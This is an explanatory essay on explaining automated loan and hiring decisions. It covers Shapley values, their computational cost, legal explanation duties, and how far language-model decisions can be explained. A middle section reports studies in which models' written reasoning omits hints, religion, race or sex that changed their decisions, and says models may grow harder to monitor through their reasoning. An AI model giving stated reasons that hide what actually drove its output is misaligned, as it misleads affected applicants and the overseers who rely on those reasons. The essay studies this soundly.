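| Home first | 125 to 100: −25 | 75 to 125: +50 |
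| **Average** | **0** | **+25** |

The calculation attributes her score entirely to a fact that had no bearing on it, rather than to the fact that determined it. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a similar example, a decision tree in which an irrelevant factor has the largest Shapley value.

The figures are defensible because they explain why this applicant differs from the average, and homeownership matters a great deal for the half of applicants who have no guarantor. The disagreement is about whether a factor should get credit for the difference it makes to other applicants. The formula includes that difference because it averages over stages at which part of the applicant's file is still unknown, but she would probably not want it included in an explanation of her own score.

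Critics could also object that such models are artificial. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) addresses this objection by arguing that the number of counterexamples is sufficient evidence. The counterexamples prove that the problem exists, but they don't establish how often it occurs in the models that lenders use.

In *The Explanation Game* (2025), the critics object only to the function v, which assigns a value to each group of factors, and no longer to Shapley's rule for dividing the total. Létoffé and colleagues therefore keep the rule and base v on the logical definition. In a simple version, a group is worth 1 if it guarantees the result and 0 if it does not. The guarantor then receives 1 and the home 0. For the refusal in the main example, the two defaults again receive 1/2 each.

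### How much calculation does it take?

Three factors form eight groups, so the lender can calculate everything by hand. Each further factor doubles the number of groups, so n factors form 2ⁿ. Thirty factors form 1,073,741,824 groups. For SCHUFA's old scores, which used more than 250 criteria, the number of groups has at least 76 digits. If the reference is an average, the lender also has to average over many applicants for each group.

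Some models allow a shortcut for calculating Shapley values. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that if the factors are statistically independent, calculating these values is exactly as hard as calculating the model's average output. The average is easy to calculate for linear regression, decision trees, and models that add up the outputs of many trees. For logistic regression and common neural networks, calculating it belongs to a class of counting problems with no known efficient method. The paper also cites Arenas, Barceló, Bertossi and Monet, who found an efficient method for certain logical circuits.

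*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) extends these results and separates tree models that output a number from those that output a class.

| Model and output | Exact Shapley values with independent factors |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | Efficient |
| Decision tree | Efficient |
| Many trees whose outputs add up to a score | Efficient |
| Many trees that output a class, such as "refuse" | Intractable in general |
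| Logistic regression that outputs a probability | Intractable in general |
| Neural networks of common types | Intractable in general |

The rows on tree models show that a lender using such a model can efficiently calculate contributions to the score but not, in general, contributions to the refusal, which are more useful to the applicant.

The result for logistic regression is surprising because the method is simple, and it was the one SCHUFA used. A logistic regression adds up weighted factors, as a linear regression does, and then converts the sum into a probability. This conversion causes the difficulty. If a company explains the sum instead of the probability, it needs only one subtraction per factor. The person then receives contributions in points instead of percentage points, which seems a minor drawback.

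"Intractable" also describes how the amount of calculation grows with the number of factors. A lender whose model has 12 factors can still go through all 4,096 groups of factors, whatever the type of model.

Correlated factors make the conditional version much harder to calculate. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that it can be intractable even for a model that only returns one of its inputs. They also found that TreeSHAP, a popular algorithm for decision trees, did not calculate exactly what it was supposed to, and that no efficient algorithm is likely to. The 2025 results show that the marginal version can still be calculated efficiently for trees and linear regression under some forms of correlation. The marginal version, which Janzing and colleagues prefer on principle, therefore also takes less computation.

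When an exact calculation takes too long, companies estimate. The simplest way is to draw orders at random and average the results. In the loan example, each random order gives the first default either 100 points or nothing, so an estimate from 100 orders would typically be off by about 5 points. The applicant might read that one default lowered her score by 46 points and the other by 54, although the model treats them identically. With 10,000 orders, the typical error falls to half a point. For some models, even a good approximation would take too long to compute, according to *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021).

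Huang and Marques-Silva compared the SHAP software's estimates with exact values, using models simple enough for the exact values to be calculated. The estimates essentially never matched the exact values, and they almost never ranked the factors in the right order. The models had only yes-or-no inputs, all equally likely, so the result may not carry over to credit data. Still, a company that is legally responsible for an accurate explanation should check its estimates against exact values wherever it can.

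The logical approach does not, in general, require less computation. Huang and Marques-Silva proposed a measure of importance that assigns zero to irrelevant factors, but it requires listing all the minimal sets, which is hard for a complex model. Létoffé and colleagues point out that an efficient method can list all the contrastive explanations for a single decision tree.

### Do the figures predict the effect of a change?

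A refused applicant usually wants to know what would happen if something in her file were different. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that nobody can reliably infer this from Shapley values if the model is flexible enough. Their theorem covers every method that is complete, meaning that the contributions add up to the difference from the reference, and linear, meaning roughly that factors that don't interact receive the same contributions as they would separately.

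The proof shows that, for any contribution, say +30 for income, and any behaviour at incomes close to the applicant's, some model has both. The contribution also depends on how the model treats the reference cases, which may have very different incomes, so one can adjust the model there until the contribution is +30. Somebody who sees just the +30 can therefore only guess whether a higher income would raise or lower the score.

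A factor can contribute positively to a score even when increasing it would lower the score. Suppose a score rises with the length of the credit history up to ten years and falls slowly after that. A person with twelve years of history may still score well above average, so the history makes a positive contribution, but another year would lower the score.

The theorem does not apply to linear models, where the contributions do reveal the direction of the effect. For flexible models it is a worst-case result, so it does not show how often the problem occurs in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, one of them about credit approval. They trained ten neural networks on each, varied the inputs of 20 examples by up to a tenth of their range, and checked whether SHAP had correctly indicated which direction would raise the output. Its accuracy was close to that of guessing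 in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that look only at the model's behaviour near the example, such as LIME, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but not reliably. The experiments used only neural networks, so they do not show how well SHAP would do with tree models.

Their remedy is to run the model again with changed inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check ten factors and detect, with over 90 per cent reliability, whether a 5 per cent change in a factor moves the output by more than 1 per cent. This assumes that the output never changes faster than the input. A computer can do that many runs quickly for most credit models. The results are much closer to the what-if figures that the Bayreuth court ordered than to an attribution.

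*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution to single factors fails even for very simple functions with just one group of correlated factors. This weakens the paper's objection that the result is unsurprising because nobody should expect a simple sum to describe a highly complicated model. Attribution to whole groups works in those simple cases. It also works in the loan example, where the two defaults together account for exactly 100 points and any split between them is a convention.

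Laberge (2024) finds that if all the attribution techniques give the same answer for a model, that answer matches the explanation of an additive model, in which every factor has its own separate effect. A lender could therefore run several techniques and treat agreement as a sign that the figures are safe to send. In the example, the techniques would disagree about the defaults, which would at least warn the lender that something there overlaps.

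### When retraining changes the main reason

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when factors are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can at once be faithful to the model, stay the same when the developer retrains the model, and give every factor a definite place. They checked the proof by computer. They also found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets.

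Caraker and colleagues give the example of a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income. The two are closely related, so a model can rely on either. If a lender trains the model 20 times on the same data, changing only the random numbers that start training, income may come out as the most important factor in about half the runs and the debt ratio in the other half. They conclude that the reasons in an American refusal letter could depend on chance.

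That is true, but it does not make the letter false. The lender used only one of the 20 models to refuse the applicant, and a letter that correctly reports what drove that model's output is faithful. The theorem also concerns a factor's importance across all applicants, whereas the letter is about one person. Chance entered when the lender chose that model, and the applicant may well have a complaint about that.

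Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging each factor's SHAP importance over at least 25 models and reporting a tie where two factors are interchangeable. This is sensible for a developer who wants to understand the data. It would be doubtful under the GDPR as an explanation to a refused applicant, because the Court of Justice requires an account of the procedure actually applied, and the average would include at least 24 models that were not used to decide her application.

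### Is the Shapley value the only lawful method?

In the textbook, Molnar suggests that Shapley values might be the only legally compliant method where the law requires an explanation, citing the EU's right to explanation, because they rest on a solid theory and distribute the effects fairly. Molnar, who is not a lawyer, calls this only an intuition.

None of the laws and rulings so far mentions Shapley values or sets conditions that only Shapley values could meet. They call for or accept what-if figures, ratings and weights, the parameters and operations themselves, or a comparison with average points.

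Shapley values may not be enough. The applicant would learn from what-if figures of the kind the Court of Justice suggested that deleting one default changes nothing and deleting both raises her score by 100. She can learn neither fact from "50, 50 and 20", and Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem means that the same gap will appear with many flexible models. A lender could send Shapley values along with what-if statements, but it would then be relying mainly on the what-if statements to meet its legal duty.

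The theory behind the method is also not enough to support Molnar's argument. It specifies how to divide a total only after someone has decided what each group of factors is worth. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes in its survey of the field that this decision substantially affects the result. "Fair" here means that the division satisfies Shapley's conditions, and a lender can satisfy all of them with a reference case that makes the explanation useless.

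Molnar's suggestion would hold under a law that nobody has yet passed. The law would have to require one figure per factor, require the figures to add up to the whole difference from a reference case, and adopt the other three conditions. Only the Shapley value would then comply. The law would also have to name the reference case. Otherwise the lender could choose a person with one default as the reference case and truthfully tell the applicant that her own two defaults had not counted against her.

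## Can it be done when a language model makes the decision?

With a scoring model, the lender can at least list the inputs. It no longer has such a list if a language model reads the application instead. A language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Today's models can read a CV or a loan file and return a decision with reasons.

Suppose the applicant with two defaults writes the lender a letter about her job, her debts and the illness that made her miss two payments. Software splits the letter into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model calculates its answer from the whole sequence. The lender could treat each token as a factor and estimate its Shapley value, but a fragment of a word is not a reason for refusing a loan. It could group the tokens into sentences or topics, but the figures would depend on the grouping,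 as they did with the defaults.

Some influences don't belong to any particular passage. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found two models that approved more loans when the application had a formal tone, which is a property of the whole letter. Other influences come from outside the application. When Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added a company's name, location and culture to the instructions for screening CVs, models that had treated Black and White candidates almost equally began to favour Black candidates. The lender's instructions are therefore a factor, as the cutoff was in the simple model, and so is whatever the model learned in training about people who write such letters.

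### Can the model explain itself?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. The lender could send the applicant this text. It would cost little to provide and be easy to read, but it might not accurately describe what drove the result.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They added a hint about the answer to some multiple-choice questions, for example in the metadata. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The reasoning tended to be longer when it left out the hint, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily more honest.

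Young ran the same kind of test on 12 open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for others to use. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model family and training method than on size. A keyword search also found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. The difference matters to the applicant because a lender would probably send her the final answer. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

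*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mention such cues significantly more often than other models do. But even the best model in Young's test left out about one hint in ten, and the applicant can't tell whether her own explanation has left one out.

### What the stated reasons left out in hiring and lending

Karvonen and Marks tested something closer to a real decision than a quiz with a planted hint. They gave models pairs of CVs that differed only in signs of the candidate's race or sex, such as the name, and told the models not to discriminate. In the more realistic versions of the task, interview rates still differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Mentioning membership of a historically Black college's alumni network was enough to produce a difference, so deleting names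 from CVs would not solve the problem.

Karvonen and Marks examined the 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped when they changed the race or sex. The model's reasoning never mentioned either. They suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful on hard problems, where a model needs the steps to reach the answer. A model can screen a CV without those steps and then produce a plausible justification for either outcome. If that is right, lending and hiring are among the worst places to rely on a model's own explanation.

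Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unmentioned factors without choosing candidates in advance. They had a language model read some of the applications and propose attributes that might matter. For each attribute, they produced two versions of many applications, one with the attribute and one without, and counted how often the decision changed. They reported an attribute only if the effect was statistically significant and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30 per cent of the changed decisions.

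Researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In the loan task, five models favoured women and three favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English, mostly without citing these things as reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It refused one application and approved another that was identical except for a sentence about religion. The reason given for the refusal was that the applicant's debts were too high for the income, and the reason given for the approval was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Neither explanation mentioned religion, and each would have seemed reasonable on its own.

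These effects are averages, and most are small. They show that the stated reasons are incomplete, but not that religion decided any particular refusal. To test that, the lender has to change the sentence in that person's file and run the model again.

Fair-sounding reasoning is also not evidence of a fair decision. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that bias in the written thinking was not highly correlated with bias in the output.

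The hiring and loan tests used models from 2025 or earlier, but there is little reason to expect newer ones to be more open about their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down. Some later training also makes models better at controlling what the written reasoning contains. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect, but expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

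### Tracing the computation inside the model

If the written reasons are unreliable, researchers can examine the model's internal computation. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found that gender, race and social class affected how several models internally represented a person's expertise, even where the outputs showed no disparity. Altering that representation directly changed the models' behaviour in a hiring task.

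The most ambitious attempt to describe a whole computation is the attribution graph, a diagram of the steps between a prompt and the next token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one roughly as follows:

1. They train a substitute for the model's neurons. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so the substitute uses units called features, which often respond to one recognisable concept.
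2. They run the prompt and record which features are active. Wherever the features fail to reproduce the original model's calculation, they add an "error node" to make up the difference.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. To make these contributions add up, they hold the model's attention fixed. Attention is the mechanism that moves information from one part of the text to another.
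4. They remove the less important parts. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, at the cost of a fifth of the behaviour explained.
5. They group features with related meanings by hand and give each group a name.
6. They suppress or replace a group in the original model and check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph showed a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

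A graph can also expose a false explanation. In another test, the model had to calculate five times a cosine, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. In its written reasoning, the model gave a value for the cosine as if it had calculated it, but the graph showed that the value came from dividing the suggested answer by five. This would be ideal evidence for a refused applicant, who could compare the stated reason with the process that produced it.

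The method doesn't work often enough to explain every decision in full. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The features and error nodes together reproduce the output exactly, so the account is complete in a sense, but nobody can interpret the error nodes, and the substitute model may produce the same output in a different way from the original. When Ameisen and colleagues ran their largest substitute for a small test model without the error nodes, it matched the original's top prediction on only half of the test prompts.

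The graphs also leave out why the model attended to one part of the text and not another. In the cosine example, they did not show why the model used the hint. In a loan decision, this gap could hide what the applicant wants to know, such as why a remark about her illness counted for more than her salary.

The length of the text is another obstacle. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it took a few hours of human effort to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words. A loan file may run to thousands of words, and each graph explains only one token of output. If the model reasons before it decides, it also performs a computation for every token of that reasoning.

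Labelling the graphs has since become much cheaper. Anthropic released the tools for open-weight models in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). A year later, Patel, Zhang and Hu used a language model to do the grouping (*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, 2026). This work can take a researcher one to two hours. With the model, it cost about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a larger one. The labels included the intermediate step for 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas.

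However, they used a small model and simple questions, and on arithmetic the labels were too coarse to show the known structure. Making labels easier to produce also doesn't address the error nodes or the missing account of attention. A lender that rents a model over the internet normally can't produce a graph, because it has no access to the model's internals.

### Tracing a decision back to the training data

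The model's tendencies come from its training data, so a complete account might also name the texts responsible. Ideally, researchers would apply the leave-one-out test from the loan example to the training texts: remove one text, retrain the model and see what changes. This would require a new training run for every text, which is infeasible for a large language model.

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. In the notation of Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, the influence of a training text z on an output z′ is

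I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. The two gradients, ∇L, describe how the loss on each text responds to small changes in the model's parameters. H describes how the average training loss curves around the final parameters, which determines how far those parameters would shift if z counted for slightly less. A high value means that the model would probably have been worse at predicting z′ without z.

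H has a row and a column for every parameter. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters, for which H would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Researchers therefore have to approximate H. The 2023 study also covered only the early stage of training, before developers turn a model into an assistant. It could suggest which texts made a response possible, but not why the finished assistant gave that response instead of another, which is what a refused applicant wants to know.

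Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the approximations find the right texts. They trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a certain fact or grammatical pattern, and kept the questions that only the model with those sentences got right. They checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86 per cent of the ten top-ranked sentences contained it. For facts, at most 35 per cent mentioned both things the fact connects, such as Paris and France. Most of the other sentences were related, for instance by mentioning Paris alone. These rankings could help a researcher, but they would be weak evidence for telling someone which texts led to her refusal.

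They also cite a study of much larger models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the top 500 in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent findings that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to what happens when researchers remove or reweight the data.

Even a perfect calculation would have the problem of the two defaults. If a thousand web pages contain the same prejudice, removing one changes little, so the calculation assigns each page almost no influence. Different methods can also give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim.

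### What could the lender truthfully tell her?

The lender can give the applicant every input the model received in her case: her letter, any credit data and the instructions. But she could not tell from them which ones mattered to the decision.

The lender can also edit her file and run the model again. Because a language model may give different answers to the same text, the lender should run each version several times. If the model refuses her in all 20 runs with the original file, in all 20 with either default alone removed, and in only one of 20 with both removed, the lender could write, "With both defaults removed, the system would almost certainly have approved your application. Removing only one would not have helped." This is true however the model works internally, provided the edits change nothing else and the lender uses the same version of the model that refused her.

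It could add the results of tests across many applications, such as the difference in approval rates when only the applicant's sex changes. With an open-weight model, it could also reduce some of these differences. Karvonen and Marks found the directions in four models' internal activity that correspond to race and sex, and neutralised them. The remaining differences in interview rates were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5.

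The lender can't truthfully say that it has named every factor. Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain attributes, and their method found 85 per cent of these planted biases, but the attributes were already on its list of things to test. The method can't find an attribute that nobody thinks of testing. If the letter contains the applicant's address, the lender can't be certain that the address had no influence, whereas with the simple model it could. It can only say that changing the address made no difference in its tests.

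### Does "complexity is no excuse" rule language models out?

Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, complicated calculations don't excuse a failure to explain a decision, so a lender that can't explain a language model's decision must presumably decide another way. None of the rulings described so far concerned a language model, so it is uncertain how strict this limit is.

If a what-if statement is enough, as the Court suggested it could be for credit profiles, the lender may use a language model as long as it runs the tests. If the lender must also set out the principles the model actually applied, it can't comply while using a large model, because nobody can currently extract those principles from one. The what-if reading seems more likely to prevail for an ordinary refusal, since it helps the applicant contest the decision. It is less convincing when she suspects discrimination, because the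 lender chooses which changes to test.

French law is more restrictive. It requires public bodies to explain wholly automated decisions in detail, and it is hard to see how they could do so if they used a language model. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) argues more generally that advances in AI capabilities must not make AI systems harder to scrutinize. Existing legal duties only partly support that position, because a lender can meet some of them by testing a model it does not understand.

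Having an employee approve each decision may not solve the lender's problem, because an employee who relied on the model's written reasons would have found no mention of race or sex in any of the 63 flipped hiring decisions. The lender would be safer using the language model only to copy facts from the letter into a form that the applicant can check, and using a simple scoring rule to make the decision.

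## Why do people prefer a few causes, and are they better served by them?

When people explain something to each other, they rarely name every cause they know. In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill discussed a man who eats a certain dish and dies. People say the dish killed him, although he might have survived with a different constitution or in better health. Mill thought the cause, strictly speaking, was all these conditions together, and that nobody had philosophical grounds for singling one out.

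David Lewis described explaining an event as giving someone information about its causal history, which usually reaches back further than anyone can trace. Peter Railton imagined an "ideal explanatory text" that would set out the whole history and the laws at work in it. Nobody will ever write one, but an ordinary explanation can convey part of what it would contain. If Lewis and Railton are right, a lender that gives one true reason for a refusal has given a real explanation, though it still has to choose which part of the history to give.

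### How people choose among causes

Mill considered the choice of causes more or less arbitrary. Germund Hesslow later objected that different people tend to make the same choice, so they must be following common rules. AI researchers know about these rules largely through the computer scientist Tim Miller. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, because most people who designed explanations for AI systems were relying on their own intuition. He concluded that people "rarely, if ever" expect a complete cause. Molnar's advice to give one to three reasons comes from this review.

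According to Hesslow, an explanation accounts for a difference between one thing and the others it is compared with. The defaults of the applicant with 480 points explain why the lender refused her instead of approving her, while her short credit history explains why she scored lower than someone with one default and a long history.

Philosophers use the word "foil" for the alternative that the person has in mind. It is the point of comparison, like the reference case in a Shapley calculation. People often leave the foil unstated, and Miller regards inferring it as a serious difficulty for AI systems. The difficulty is less serious for a refused loan, because the applicant nearly always wants to know why the loan was refused rather than approved. Some philosophers also doubt that every question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber think that people who ask out of curiosity want an unbroken chain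 of causes, whereas people who ask about something unexpected want a contrast. Most refused applicants probably didn't expect the refusal, so they would want a contrast.

People also prefer abnormal causes. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told participants about a Mr Jones, who dies when a truck hits his car. In one version he had taken an unusual route home, and in another he had taken his usual route but left work early. When participants completed a sentence beginning "if only", they tended to change whichever was unusual, the route or the departure time. The story is only a few paragraphs long, but the psychologist Denis Hilton counted more than 20 events and 30 causes in it.

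People also treat breaking a rule as abnormal. In one experiment that Miller describes, two people each took a pen, leaving none, but only one had permission. Participants rated the action of the person without permission as more than three times as strong a cause of the shortage as the other person's. Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe argued in 2009 that focusing on abnormal causes is useful because the abnormal event is often the one worth changing. That would make the defaults a good choice for the refusal letter, since they are less common among applicants than a short history and they kept her from getting the loan.

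What counts as abnormal depends on what the listener takes for granted. People explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 by its faulty seals, not by the oxygen in the atmosphere, because everyone knows oxygen is present at every launch. A bank employee may likewise take the cutoff of 550 for granted and leave it out of an explanation, although the applicant may never have heard of it.

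Third, people prefer causes that somebody could have controlled. Vittorio Girotto and colleagues gave participants a story about a man who comes home late and finds his wife unconscious. He had stopped at a bar and been held up by three other delays, such as abnormal traffic. To imagine a different outcome, most participants removed the visit to the bar, wherever it came in the sequence. In lending, this preference can be unhelpful. The applicant has more control over the future length of her credit history than over defaults already on file, so a lender that picked the most controllable factor would tell her about the length of her credit history, which had no bearing on the refusal.

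The two defaults make it hard to choose causes, because neither was necessary for the refusal. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure of responsibility that handles such cases. It gives a factor a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that factor. The refusal would depend on either default if the other were removed, so N is 1 and each default has a responsibility of 1/2. The short history has a responsibility of 0. The Shapley values for the refusal happen to be the same. In a game in which teams won or lost by counting triangles, a version of Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted how much responsibility people assigned to each player better than two rival models did.

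Miller also distinguishes finding causes from explaining them. A developer who extracts the chain of causes from a model and displays it has not necessarily explained the decision, because most people without training cannot interpret the chain. This is a good argument against sending an applicant only a table of contributions, but a weaker one for withholding the table. Most of the experiments in the review concern stories about accidents, illnesses and animals, in which the participants had nothing at stake and no reason to suspect the person explaining.

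### Do people really prefer fewer causes?

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, tested the preference for fewer causes. Participants played a doctor on an alien planet, treating a patient with sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease always caused both symptoms, and two other diseases caused one symptom each. When participants were not told how common the diseases were, 96 per cent chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation.

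That choice could have been sensible, since catching two diseases is normally less likely than catching one. So in a second experiment, Lombrozo told 144 participants how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In one version, having both common diseases was ten times as likely as having the single rare one, yet seven of 18 participants still chose the single disease. Across all versions, participants behaved as if they had started out believing the simpler explanation was about four times as likely as the other.

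The preference for a single cause also appears to have distorted people's memory of how common the rare disease was. In the third experiment, 108 participants saw pictures of healthy and sick aliens instead of reading figures. In one version, about 7 per cent of the aliens had the rare disease, and the two-disease explanation was twice as likely as the rare disease. Participants who still chose the rare disease later estimated on average that 19 per cent of the aliens had it, while those who chose the two diseases estimated 8 per cent.

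Clear information greatly weakened the preference for a single cause. When Lombrozo told participants how many aliens had both common diseases at once, only 17 per cent chose the single disease, compared with 61 per cent without that information at the same disease rates. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the most satisfying one had a much smaller effect, reducing the figure to 46 per cent.

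These participants had to guess which explanation was true, whereas a lender does not have to guess whether its model used one default or two. The experiments may therefore be more relevant to applicants who get no explanation and settle on a single cause themselves. They do not show that an applicant with two defaults would rather hear about only one.

Zemla and colleagues (2017) studied explanations that people had written outside the lab and found a preference for more causes rather than fewer. They took 24 answers to eight questions about history, health, law and social policy from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum, and had 235 participants rate one answer each. Answers that participants considered more complex tended to get higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.49. Quality ratings correlated more strongly, at 0.64, with the number of separate starting causes in an answer.

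A second experiment used six puzzles, such as why China's population kept growing under the one-child policy. Each puzzle had two explanations that gave different causes, and a third that combined them. For the China puzzle, one explanation was that the policy exempted ethnic minorities and rural families, and the other was that people were living longer and rich couples could afford the fines. Of the 90 participants, 75 gave the combined versions higher ratings on average, and no combined version did worse than either of its parts.

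Zemla and colleagues suggested that people want enough causes to make the result seem inevitable. *Is simplicity always desirable in an explanation?*, a commentary by the Psychonomic Society, suggests instead that people have learned that events like population growth have several causes. A second commentary, *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation*, compares causes to arguments, since several arguments can make a stronger case than one. If that is right, a long explanation may persuade people without being accurate. One of the China explanations relied on a falling death rate, although the rate had risen slightly, and participants had no reason to check.

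Later researchers found that people sometimes prefer simple explanations and sometimes complex ones. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults each compared a simple explanation with a complex one. They preferred the simple one most strongly when choosing between one and two causes for two separate effects, as in the alien experiments. The preference was modest when two causes had to act together to produce a single effect, and under a third arrangement people preferred the complex explanation. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, explain why the two preferences can conflict. A simple explanation is usually more probable before anyone looks at the evidence, but a complex one often fits the evidence better.

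### Number, length or relevance?

A short explanation can have few causes, few words or only the causes that matter, and most experiments change more than one of these at once. In the forum answers, both the number of causes and the number of words predicted quality. After Zemla and colleagues controlled for how well written each answer was, the number of words no longer reliably predicted quality, and the evidence for the number of causes was borderline. In their second experiment, the combined explanations had more causes and were also longer, so the two effects cannot be separated.

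*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) tested several kinds of length separately. Participants checked whether a system's output was consistent with an explanation of it. Any added complexity made them slower and less satisfied, but extra lines and newly defined concepts slowed them more than longer lines or repeated terms did. In the follow-up, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), by Lage and colleagues, participants also had to predict the system's output and judge whether a change in the input would change the correctness of a recommendation.

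A list of two hundred factors would be slow to read because each factor adds a line and many introduce an unfamiliar concept. But the results do not show that four reasons, the most that American lenders normally give, is the right number. A lender could also save an applicant some effort by using familiar terms. Rossberg et al. (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, had people rate whether they would understand a loan decision justified by a particular factor, for example a refusal because the customer's credit score was 56.95. Choosing factors that people understand is harmless if the lender does it before building the model, but if the lender does it afterwards, the explanation may omit the factor that decided the case.

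Relevance seems to matter more than brevity. Joanna Korman and Sangeet Khemlani found in five studies that people judge some explanations more complete than others, even though all explanations leave something out. In their account, as summarised in *New theory on explanatory completeness*, people consider an explanation complete when its causes and effects fit into a single picture. "Either of your two defaults was enough for a refusal" connects the facts to the result in this way, but a list of three items with no link to the outcome does not.

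Giving people a few relevant causes can also influence what they intend to do. The Psychonomic Society's *A little explanation goes a long way (and further than facts)* describes a study of health advice in which one group received a short causal explanation. In that group, 66 per cent said they would replace the last few days of their antibiotics if they dropped them down the drain, compared with fewer than half in each of the two other groups. The study recorded only what participants said they would do. The advice was also good, whereas an equally convincing explanation of a lender's mistake could lead an applicant to accept it.

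### What helps people understand a system?

The clearest evidence for fuller explanations comes from a small study of music recommendations, *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013). It distinguishes two qualities that discussions of short explanations often confuse. An explanation is sound if what it contains is true of the system, and complete if it covers all of the system. Leaving out a factor makes an explanation less complete, while describing a simpler rule than the one the system used makes it less sound.

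The researchers built a recommender that first found listeners with similar tastes and then used 100 decision trees to choose songs. They gave each of 17 people one of four sets of explanations on paper, played them up to eight songs, and asked after each song why the system had picked it. They counted the correct and incorrect statements in the answers and converted the counts into a score from 0 to 10.

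| Explanations | What happened |
|---|---|
| High soundness, high completeness | Three of the four best scores, and generally the most trust |
| Low soundness, high completeness | Second-best average score, but the three lowest trust ratings |
| Medium soundness, medium completeness | Mostly low scores |
| High soundness, low completeness | Some of the worst scores, and little sense that the effort was worthwhile |

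The people with the fullest explanations understood the system best and still thought that reading them was worth the effort, although Kulesza and colleagues had expected the medium version to be the best compromise. In the low-soundness version, each song's sheet named a single feature, such as loudness. One participant could not understand why the system kept using loudness and ignored everything else. She was right to be suspicious, because the sheet described a much simpler rule than the real one.

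With only four or five people in each group, chance could explain much of the differences. The most complete sets of explanations also went beyond a list of factors by including a diagram of the whole process, and half of the participants who correctly described how the system chose artists had referred to the diagram. The results therefore support telling people how a system works more than giving them a figure for every factor.

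A full list of inputs may not reassure applicants. All 17 participants received a complete list of the song features that the system could use, but at some point each assumed that it used something else, such as the tone of the singer's voice. One participant read the list several times and then asked whether the system considered the lyrics. Similarly, an applicant may continue to suspect that their address counted even if it is missing from the lender's list.

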